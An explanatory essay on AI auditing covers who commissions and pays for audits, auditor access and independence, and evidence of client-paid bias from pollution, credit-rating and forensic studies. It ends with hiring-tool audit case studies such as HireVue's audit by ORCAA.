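# Who commissions an AI audit, and how that shapes what it finds

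## What an AI audit is and who can order one

In an AI audit, an auditor checks an AI system, or the way an organisation builds or uses one, against a stated criterion and reports the findings. Auditors have examined programs that rank job applicants, scores that predict reoffending, facial recognition software and the language models behind chatbots. The criterion can be a legal threshold, an error rate or a promise in the company's own safety policy. The report may go to the public or a regulator, or it may stay with the client's lawyers.

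*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, traces AI auditing to three earlier practices. Modern financial auditing began in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety auditing developed in response to dangerous factories during the Industrial Revolution. Since the 1950s, social scientists have used "audit study" to mean a kind of field experiment. In one, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding names.

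These two predecessors differ in the auditor's relationship to the subject. An accountant needs the cooperation of the company under audit, and in Michael Power's account of the profession, the work mainly produces comfort. The résumé experiment worked only because employers did not know about it, and researchers in that tradition often set out to expose an injustice. AI auditing draws on both traditions, so "audit" can now mean either a service that a company buys or an investigation that it would have preferred to avoid.

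### Auditing, testing and consultancy

Every serious developer tests its own systems, but an audit also gives readers a judgement they can rely on about whether the organisation's information is accurate or the system meets the relevant standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models, uses "evaluation" for any measurement of a system's properties and "verification" for a check on whether a particular claim is true. An audit can draw on both. For example, an engineer who measures how often a face-matching program fails on people with darker skin is testing it. That measurement becomes part of an audit when someone compares it with a maximum acceptable rate and reports whether the program passes.

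Consultancy is harder to separate from auditing, because the same firms often sell both. A consultant tells a client how to improve a hiring tool, whereas an auditor tells a reader, who may not be the client, whether the tool meets a standard. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the four British regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, concluded in *Auditing algorithms* (2022) that an audit without commonly agreed standards can provide only advice, not assurance. By that test, much of what firms sell as AI auditing is consultancy. Agreed standards barely existed in 2022, and those for the most capable models were still rudimentary when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

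### First, second and third parties

The most common way to classify AI audits is by the auditor's relationship to the company or public body being audited. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) distinguishes three types. An internal team carries out a first-party audit, as at Amazon, which abandoned a hiring algorithm after its own review found that it discriminated against women. A contractor carries out a second-party audit. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that this makes PwC and Deloitte second-party auditors when they sell audits as a service. A third-party audit comes from independent people or organisations with no contractual relationship to the audited party, such as the ProPublica journalists who analysed a reoffending score in 2016.

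Many companies would call an audit "third-party" even if they had paid for it. In 2021 academic researchers working as contractors examined the code of pymetrics, a firm that screens job candidates, and pymetrics advertised the result as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". Many members of the research community whose conference had accepted the paper protested in an open letter, because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. The broad usage persists. Brundage and colleagues call the auditors in their proposal third parties, including when the audited company pays them, and OpenAI, in *strengthening safety with external testing*, applies the term to the outside organisations it works with. Even Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe New York City's law on hiring software as a mandate for third-party audits, although the companies it covers hire the auditors.

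Some of the confusion about the term "third-party audit" is honest. In certification, "third party" has traditionally meant anyone who is neither the supplier nor the supplier's customer, regardless of who pays them. But a reader who sees "third-party audit" on a company's website learns very little about who chose the auditor.

The scheme also has gaps. It puts a newspaper, which cannot demand documents, in the same class as a government body that may have the legal power to do so. An evaluator who takes no fee but signs an access agreement is also hard to classify. The agreement is a contract, so on a strict reading the audit is second-party.

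### What the commissioner decides

Several decisions shape an audit, and it helps to ask who made each one. The commissioner is whoever decides that the audit will take place and chooses the auditor. Somebody must also decide who pays, what the scope is (which system, which harms, which period, which groups of people) and what criterion to use. Further decisions determine the auditor's access to the system and its records, and who controls publication, including any redaction right, which lets the audited party remove material before the report appears. The last decision is whether anyone must change, stop or repay anything because of the findings.

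Few commissioners control all of these. A newspaper chooses its own question and publishes what it finds, but it cannot make a company share its internal records. A company that voluntarily hires an auditor controls almost everything, including whether anyone outside the company reads the report. The main arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sets scope and criterion | Access | Who controls publication | What must follow |
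|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary client-paid audit | Audited party | Audited party | Audited party, in negotiation with the auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the audited party | Nothing, unless the contract provides for it |
| Mandated client-paid audit | Audited party, within legal limits on independence | Audited party | The law in outline; auditor and client fill in the rest | Varies with the law | The law usually requires at least a summary | Whatever duties and penalties the law attaches |
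| Public audit | A state audit office, inspector general or regulator does the work itself or appoints someone | Usually the state | The public body, within its remit | Legal powers to demand records, data or interviews | The public body, within confidentiality law | Regulators can often order changes or fine; audit offices mostly recommend |
| Adversarial audit | The auditor appoints itself | Newsrooms, universities, donors | The auditor | Outside queries, public records, data from users | The auditor | Nothing directly; pressure comes through press, courts and politics |
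| Unpaid work on access granted by the company | Company and auditor agree | The auditor's own funders | Negotiation between the two | Whatever the company grants, sometimes a great deal | The auditor, often subject to a redaction right | Nothing, unless the company has committed itself |

The pymetrics study belongs in the first row, and New York's hiring law and the European Union's audit rules for very large online platforms belong in the second. As an example of a public audit, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum cites Australia's competition regulator, which inspected the travel site Trivago's algorithms and found that they favoured hotels paying Trivago higher commissions. ProPublica's work on reoffending scores was an adversarial audit. The last row covers nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at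 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the AI company Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

Real cases sometimes fit more than one row. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can commission a "skilled person" to report on a firm it supervises, so the regulator decides that an examination will happen and an outside expert carries it out. When the British competition authority was investigating Google's plans for advertising technology in the Chrome browser, Google offered to appoint a monitoring trustee to check its internal processes. Google made that offer under pressure from the regulator, and part of the trustee's job was to check how Google had applied criteria agreed with the regulator, so calling the arrangement "voluntary" would leave out most of what matters about it.

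### Levels of access

An auditor with the lowest level of access, called black-box access, sends the system queries from outside, much as a customer would, and studies the answers. Access to data and documents adds material such as training data, source code, logs and internal test results. Access to model internals, or white-box access, lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the calculations the model performs with them on a given input. Employee-like access lets the auditor use company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced this kind of access for a team from METR.

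These levels have no strict order, because an auditor may read a company's internal incident reports without seeing the model's weights, and the reports may be more useful for a question about management. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum makes a related distinction between governance audits, which check policies and procedures; empirical audits, which compare inputs with outputs; and technical audits, which examine the code, data and methods. An empirical audit can show that a system treats two groups differently, but generally not why or how to fix the problem.

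Researchers have debated how much access an auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors can do more with further access. Access to the model's internals lets them attack it more effectively and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, while access to documentation helps them design better-aimed tests. The two positions are compatible. The second paper also argues that readers cannot properly interpret an audit's results without knowing what access the auditor had, so failing to state this is a serious defect in any report.

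The company's routine decisions can also disrupt an audit that relies on outside queries, even when the company is acting in good faith. Brundage and colleagues list low query limits, updates midway through a test that invalidate earlier results, and unannounced switches to a weaker model at busy times.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats access, data and computing power as quantities that vary together, and suggests that more data or computing power may make an important audit possible even when a company refuses to open its model. This could help adversarial auditors, if they can afford the extra resources. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of systems built from several components, suggests that developers and managers play such large roles in audits because, as insiders, they already have the necessary access. The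 review contrasts this with an international audit programme for medical devices, which gives regulators full access to the systems they audit.

### How auditors worked in 2022, and since

Costanza-Chock and colleagues classified audits and also surveyed the people who do them, shortly before New York's law took effect. They catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations, collected 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leading practitioners. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and most respondents were American, so the percentages are rough, especially in comparisons between types of auditor.

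The work was mostly quantitative. About 77% of the auditors checked a system's accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness, and as many checked the quality of its training data, but only about half looked at whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. Most auditors devised their own methods, and just 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools, so two auditors could both certify a hiring program as fair but mean different things by "fair".

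Auditors rarely published their audits. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process; seven supplied any documentation, and four supplied results. Yet 82% of respondents thought the law should require some disclosure. Several auditors blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, said she could not demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". The auditors several respondents named as the best in the field had all published at least one audit.

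No internal auditor reported lacking the necessary data or technical access, but 58% of contractors and 50% of independent auditors did. Being hired as a contractor therefore did not reliably give an auditor access. Each group was small, so the difference between contractors and independent auditors means little, but the gap between both groups and internal auditors is hard to dismiss.

Auditors ranked cost and companies' reluctance to be audited as their two biggest obstacles. Some interviewees attributed this reluctance to legal advice, because a company that has never measured discrimination in its product may believe it can plead ignorance. Auditors who did start an audit had little control over what followed. Of 43 auditors, 28 said they lacked a commitment from the audited party to fix problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that never happened.

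More recent evidence shows several of the same conditions at the most advanced AI companies. In December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that companies took part voluntarily and that most evaluators had only black-box access. Testing rarely lasted more than a few weeks. Confidential contracts, negotiated case by case, set the scope, the access and the right to publish, and regulators and the public could rarely see their terms.

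## How being chosen and paid by the audited party changes an auditor's report

An auditor hired by a company usually wants to be hired again, and knows while writing the report that a company that dislikes it can go elsewhere. Researchers have measured how this affects reports in pollution control, bond rating, factory inspection and the criminal courts. They usually find that experts are biased towards whoever hired them, though the size of the bias varies widely. None of these studies covers AI auditors, whose working conditions only partly resemble those of the other professions.

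### A model of the auditor's choice

Suppose an auditor finds something that the client would rather keep out of the report. The auditor can state it plainly or shade it, by leaving it out, softening the wording or changing a number. Shading pays when

D × V > q × L

D is the added chance of losing the client after a bad report, and V is the value of the future work that client would bring. The deterrents to shading the report are q, the chance that somebody catches it, and L, what the auditor loses if caught.

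If a firm audits hiring software, and D is 0.4 and V is $200,000, a candid report costs the firm $80,000 on average. If L is $500,000, candour is the better choice only when q exceeds 80,000 ÷ 500,000, or 16%. With a client worth $1 million in future work, the threshold rises to 80%, which few systems of checks could reach. If the firm instead had the $200,000 client and stood to lose a licence worth $4 million, the threshold would fall to 2%.

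The numbers are invented, but researchers can observe what the terms stand for. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), a review of American financial auditing, cites evidence that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so D is above zero in practice. V can include much more than audits. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from other services, and some firms bid low for an audit in the hope of selling those services later. Legislators can change L. A 1995 US law, which the accounting industry supported, limited an auditor's liability in securities fraud cases to its own share of the blame.

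The model leaves out bribes and the money an auditor saves by skipping the work, both of which make shading more attractive. It also treats the audit firm as one person, although losing one client may barely affect a large firm but badly damage the career of the partner in charge of that account. The model also assumes that auditors know when they are shading a report, which psychologists have good reasons to doubt.

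### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. The experiment tested what happens when the audited party no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the regulator. On paper, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports.

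Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Control plants paid about INR 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit, but the visits, samples and laboratory tests would have cost about INR 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so auditors probably often skipped measurements. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review because it did not trust them. Industry then went to court to get rid of the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

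The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a treatment group and left 240 under the existing system. They changed four things for the treatment plants, each related to a different part of the model.

| Change | How it worked | Effect on the auditor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers picked an auditor, and the plant had to use it | D falls towards zero, because the plant cannot dismiss the auditor |
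| Flat fee from a central pool | INR 45,000 per audit in the first year, whatever the result | The plant no longer controls the fee, which is high enough to cover the measurements |
| Backchecks | Engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later | q rises |
| Pay for accuracy, from the second year | INR 52,500 per audit for the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the rest | L rises |

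Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took backcheck readings at a sample of control plants, which let the researchers compare the auditors' readings with a separate measurement of the same pollutant at the same place.

In the control group, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. The gap was clearest for fine particles from boiler chimneys, where auditors put 7% of control plants above the limit and the backchecks put 59% above it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. A reading in that range is compliant without looking suspiciously good. The backchecks would have shown the same cluster if plants had been tuning their equipment to stay just under the limit.

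The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some continued. At treatment plants, 39% of the particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. Plants only slightly over a limit were rarely closed or disconnected from power, while those at more than ten times the limit faced these penalties over 70% of the time. Accurate reports therefore put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of penalties. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty control plants, and it shrinks to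 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. They had reason to think those readings were genuine, because the plants had histories of violations.

### Same auditors, different reports

Better auditors being drawn to the experiment cannot account for the result, because the difference also appears within individual firms. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked in both groups at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared readings taken by the same firm, those at treatment plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than those at control plants. The difference across all firms was 15 points.

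The comparison also weakens two other explanations. If higher fees had given firms more resources, or if taking part in a study had made them more careful, their reports on control plants should have improved too. A stricter test, which uses only readings with a matching backcheck, is less conclusive because it includes fewer readings (p = 0.12). Still, the firms evidently knew how to report high pollution and did so more often when the plant had no say in hiring them. Hiring more honest auditors on the old terms would probably have achieved much less.

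The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every treatment plant received all four. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not have measured each change's effect precisely. They also expected some of the changes not to work on their own. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the client. Backchecks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

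Some clues come from outside the randomised comparison. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at treatment plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants. Audit firms also reported more accurately at control plants when they had recently been backchecked, which suggests that the risk of detection mattered by itself, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

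A reform that copied only the central pool might not produce the same results. Duflo and colleagues also warn that two years may be too short to reveal long-run problems, such as collusion between auditors and the people who check them. They roughly estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment and accuracy checks in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study.

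### When the bill goes to someone else

Other researchers have studied changes in who pays, without the other changes made in Gujarat. One such change happened in bond ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch.

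While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap closed. A general improvement in the bond market cannot explain the rise, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. The model predicts that pattern, since V is larger for a client that pays more.

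Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before. *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a report by the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008–2009 financial crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But an agency could raise every grade by one step and still rank the bonds correctly, so this evidence cannot rule out inflated ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a single agency whose surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than its more commercially minded ratings team. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

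Charging investors for ratings does not remove the conflict either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds offering higher yields. Financial rules require some investors to hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so those investors also benefit from a generous grade. Similarly, an employer that has already bought an AI hiring tool may want a favourable audit almost as much as the vendor does, in which case making the employer pay for the audit would change little.

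Payment had a smaller effect in factory inspection. Global brands hire auditors to check suppliers for child labour, blocked fire exits, unpaid wages and similar violations. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5.

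The study was observational, and nobody repeated the inspections to find the true number of violations. Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between good and bad factories. A factory might still have improved just before an audit it paid for, but the auditing company's staff told the researchers that a factory's record did not determine who paid.

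One likely reason the effect is so much smaller than in Gujarat is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that paid for its audit therefore had less power to punish a strict auditor than a plant in Gujarat did. The outcomes also differ, since a count of recorded violations does not measure false reports. Payment was one of several influences on that count. Teams recorded 4% fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, and all-female teams recorded about 6% more than all-male teams.

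### Experts who believe they are impartial

An auditor who writes down a pollution reading without taking one knows the number is false. Much of an AI audit depends instead on judgement, such as whether a test resembles real use or whether an error is serious enough to report. Bias in these judgements is harder to spot, even for the person making them.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this question on 108 psychologists and psychiatrists who assess offenders for courts. According to the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered experts a free two-day workshop in return for paid consulting on what was supposedly a large review of sexual offenders. Weeks later, each expert met a real lawyer and scored the same four case files.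 Some experts were led to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for a psychological experiment. It was wider on a checklist of psychopathic traits than on a more standardised statistical tool. Not every expert showed the bias, and few seem to have suspected it in themselves. In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the forensic psychologist Randy Otto describes his profession's attitude as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me".

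The researchers decided which side each expert worked for, so the experts' earlier opinions cannot explain the difference. In ordinary practice, those opinions matter too. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Most (68%) would accept a case from either side or the court. About 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those who would work only for the defence tended to oppose the death penalty more strongly than colleagues who would work for either side.

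Clients can also influence what audits find by choosing which auditors to hire. Cathy O'Neil has said that companies would not hire her if she demanded disclosure, which suggests that candid auditors can lose work before an audit begins. Comparing finished reports would miss this effect because it leaves out the auditors who were not hired.

Later research on forensic experts is less consistent. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers tried and failed to create the bias with letters from the opposing sides. In the paper's own online experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students assessed a statement in a child abuse case. Their final credibility ratings did not differ significantly by side, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the statement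 than those working for the accessory prosecution. A structured method for comparing competing explanations did not significantly reduce this difference. Because the case was a mock one and many participants were students, the experiment is weak evidence of how often real experts go wrong. It does suggest that an AI audit could reach a fair overall verdict while giving some of the evidence too little weight.

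Financial auditors show a similar tendency. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Auditors told that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told that an outside investor had hired them. No real client or future contract was involved. The auditors also had reason to be on guard, because the consent form mentioned bias and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. The difference was modest (p = 0.037), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how favourably they valued the items in question.

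In follow-up experiments, the researchers had people who were not auditors act for one side, then paid them to give accurate private estimates. These estimates were biased too, which suggests that the participants believed them.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues use the term "moral seduction" for the way such bias can build up over several years. An auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. The client goes a little further in the second, and objecting would now mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. By the fourth year the two may be hiding the problem together. The review also argues that auditors are vulnerable because they mostly approve figures that the client has prepared, and people accept someone else's biased proposal more readily than they make one themselves. The 2010 experiment did not support that second idea, since asking auditors to make their own valuation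 first did not change the results.

Unconscious bias limits what penalties can do, because auditors who sincerely believe a report is fair do not think they are running a risk. Raising q or L may therefore have little effect on them. Such bias may also leave no incriminating documents, so their absence is weak evidence of independence. During hearings in 2000, US regulators looked for proof that consulting work had corrupted particular audits, and industry lobbyists replied that nobody had found a case. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues would rather make auditors answer to respected experts whose views they cannot easily guess.

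### Reputation and expertise

Defenders of client-paid audits reply that auditors have a strong reason to be honest, because a report is of little use to a client if nobody believes it. A firm can lose all its clients after one exposed failure, so L may be very large. By this argument, the biggest firms should be the hardest to influence, since they have valuable reputations and do not depend on any one client. But the studies of firm size that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues reviewed were inconclusive.

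Duflo and colleagues accept part of the argument. They expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few auditors, and they found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat. But they add that highly concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without regulation. Arthur Andersen, for example, had a famous name to protect and an internal Professional Standards Group to keep its auditors honest, but senior management overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

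Whether reputation encourages strict auditing depends largely on who chooses the auditor. A plant in Gujarat that wanted a clean report had an incentive to hire an auditor known for leniency. Reputation favours strict auditors when the people relying on the report can recognise bad audits and will reject them. That requires published reports and some way to discover errors.

Another defence of close ties, long made by accounting firms, is that consulting for a client helps auditors understand its complicated books. The argument has some force, and studies disagree about whether large consulting fees bias audits. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of time. But knowing a client is different from knowing how to audit. In the factory study, teams with more training recorded more violations, while teams with a returning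 member recorded fewer.

### Which conditions hold in AI auditing

For a voluntary AI audit, D is probably high. A company that dislikes a report can change auditors or stop commissioning audits. V can also be high, especially for evaluators that specialise in the most capable models, because only a few companies build them. An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose access to the models, which it may value more than money.

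AI auditors seem to have little to lose from an inaccurate report. Few of those surveyed in 2022 shared their results, so outsiders usually could not check them for errors. Most also used their own methods, so a different result from a second auditor would not necessarily show that the first was wrong. Gujarat's regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate, but an AI auditor working under a private contract often has no comparable licence to lose.

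The lack of standard methods also matters for unconscious bias. Forensic experts hired by opposing sides disagreed more when their instrument left more room for judgement. If the same is true of AI auditors, audits of loosely defined harms should be more vulnerable to this bias than a simple comparison of error rates against a fixed threshold.

Reputation probably restrains some AI auditors. Researchers who publish depend on the opinion of their peers, who may object publicly to a company's role in a study, as they did in the open letter about the pymetrics audit. This pressure is much weaker on a firm whose reports go only to clients.

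These conditions make it reasonable to expect client-paid AI audits to lean towards the client, but they don't show by how much. Neither the 80% fall in Gujarat nor the 8% difference in factory audits can be applied directly to AI, because the first came from a badly corrupted system and a package of four reforms, and the second came from a market in which the brands kept much of the control.

An experiment like Gujarat's would need enough comparable AI systems to divide at random between auditors the companies choose and auditors someone else assigns. It would also need a second team with the same access, and a saved copy of each system so the team could repeat the tests on the same version. Even then, more candid reports might not lead to safer systems. The plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution under a regulator that could cut off their electricity, but a company that commissions a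 voluntary AI audit often faces no penalty for ignoring it.

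## How the choice of question limits what an audit can find

An auditor can measure accurately, report every result and still mislead readers, because the client decided what to examine. A company that sells ten hiring tools can commission an audit of only its best one. It can ask whether that tool treats men and women alike but not whether it treats people of different races alike, or ask both questions but not whether the tool picks good workers. The backchecks that exposed false readings in Gujarat would not reveal these omissions, since a second team repeating the same measurements would get the same results.

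### Setting the scope

The client and the auditor usually start by choosing which product to audit, and which use of it. The use matters because a score used to reject applicants automatically can do more harm than the same score shown to a recruiter who reads every application. An audit of one use therefore reveals little about the other.

Audits also need a criterion. The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases by making a company obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme. Goodman and Trehu, in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, point out that these assessments compare a company with its own goals rather than with an outside standard. An assessment Google submitted suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google's services several times during the period covered.

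A fairness criterion can leave out competence. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would usually treat groups equally but would be no help in hiring. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI résumé screening, argues that audits often assume the tool can do its job, so a poor tool may look neutral.

The choice of data can hide a problem too. The same paper describes research on age discrimination in which hiring programs looked unbiased by the usual measures, but there was a gap of ten percentage points once the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data. An auditor who has only the client's data may have little chance of finding such errors.

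The contract also determines what each side may say afterwards. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the audit company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review them before public release (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021).

### The four-fifths rule

In US hiring, the usual measure of unequal outcomes is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass a test, the ratio for women is 70 ÷ 75, or 0.93. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies set out in 1978 guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of "adverse impact", meaning that an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a disadvantage. The rule is a rough guide to which practices deserve scrutiny, and regulators also consider whether the gap is too large to be chance. New York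 City's hiring law also uses the impact ratio.

The result can depend on how the auditor divides the applicants. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Ratio to the highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 40 | 0.80 |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 0.70 |

An auditor who compares the sexes finds that the employer selected 90 of 200 men (45%) and 85 of 200 women (42.5%), a ratio of 0.94. The figures by race are the same, with 90 of 200 white applicants and 85 of 200 Black applicants selected, so the tool passes both tests. But Black women have a ratio of 0.70, which fails, and the gap is also statistically significant (z = 2.15, where the usual threshold is 1.96). The separate tests miss this gap because white women's high selection rate offsets Black women's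 low one in the comparison by sex, and Black men's high rate offsets it in the comparison by race.

### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue sells video interviews and game-based tests that employers use to assess applicants. By 2020 critics had attacked its practice of analysing candidates' faces. That spring ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's firm, audited one use of HireVue's software, the ready-made assessments for people starting their careers, including college students. The software scored candidates' recorded answers and game results on eight qualities, such as adaptability. In this use, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

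ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls the process an extended conversation. ORCAA asked HireVue staff, a HireVue client, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the company's assessments could fail, then worked out with HireVue which concerns to address. As The Markup reported, ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data. In HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), HireVue said it had not limited ORCAA's access and had supplied every analysis ORCAA requested.

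ORCAA disclosed what it had left out. It did not examine HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as sales or job performance for a particular employer. It checked whether the software's scores matched those from trained human reviewers or psychometric tests, but not whether high scores predicted good performance at work. The report's main bias measure compares groups within one characteristic at a time, so on its own it would miss the gap in the example above. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word about which fixes it had made.

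Within that scope, the audit led to the discovery that HireVue's software set aside videos for human scoring at different rates for different ethnic groups. It set aside about 5% of videos overall, because they contained too little to analyse. Much of the difference came from very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue began scoring these answers automatically, which closed the gap between groups in how often videos were sent to a human. ORCAA did not report whether those candidates got better results.

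HireVue published the audit in January 2021. In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA as concluding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had written "The assessments" in a report about HireVue's ready-made assessments. HireVue's next sentence named the early-career assessment but called it "a representative use case", whereas ORCAA had described the use case as "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. On the same day, HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), quoted the finding in full in *Industry leadership* and made the narrower claim that ORCAA had audited a representative ready-made assessment.

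Anyone could repeat the press release, but VentureBeat reported that readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page report. In its announcement, Appel (2021), *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, ORCAA did not offer a copy and sent readers to HireVue instead.

Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution think tank, criticised HireVue in a Fast Company article, which Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. Engler said he would have quoted the audit report, but HireVue had made him agree not to share it. He argued that HireVue had used a partial quotation to suggest that the audit cleared all its assessments, although the audit had not examined the ones that critics objected to, which analysed faces or predicted job performance. He also said that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations.

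HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told VentureBeat that the company had not mischaracterised the audit. HireVue told The Markup that it had published the report and had said in the press release that the audit covered a particular scenario. Zuloaga said HireVue had been open to any kind of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use. O'Neil said she could not comment. ORCAA's report only partly settles who narrowed the scope. ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" use, which suggests that HireVue had at least a large say in the choice.

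Later audits addressed some of the omitted questions. HireVue paid another auditor, Richard Landers, to examine whether its assessments were relevant to the job, and he found no weaknesses that critically undermined HireVue's approach. In January 2023, HireVue (2023) announced an audit that would test combinations of race and gender, following rules that New York City had proposed.

### The Northeastern audit of pymetrics

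A team at Northeastern University audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020. Wilson, the lead auditor, published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted report in *Algorithm Audits*, so outsiders can see most of the kinds of terms that HireVue and ORCAA kept private.

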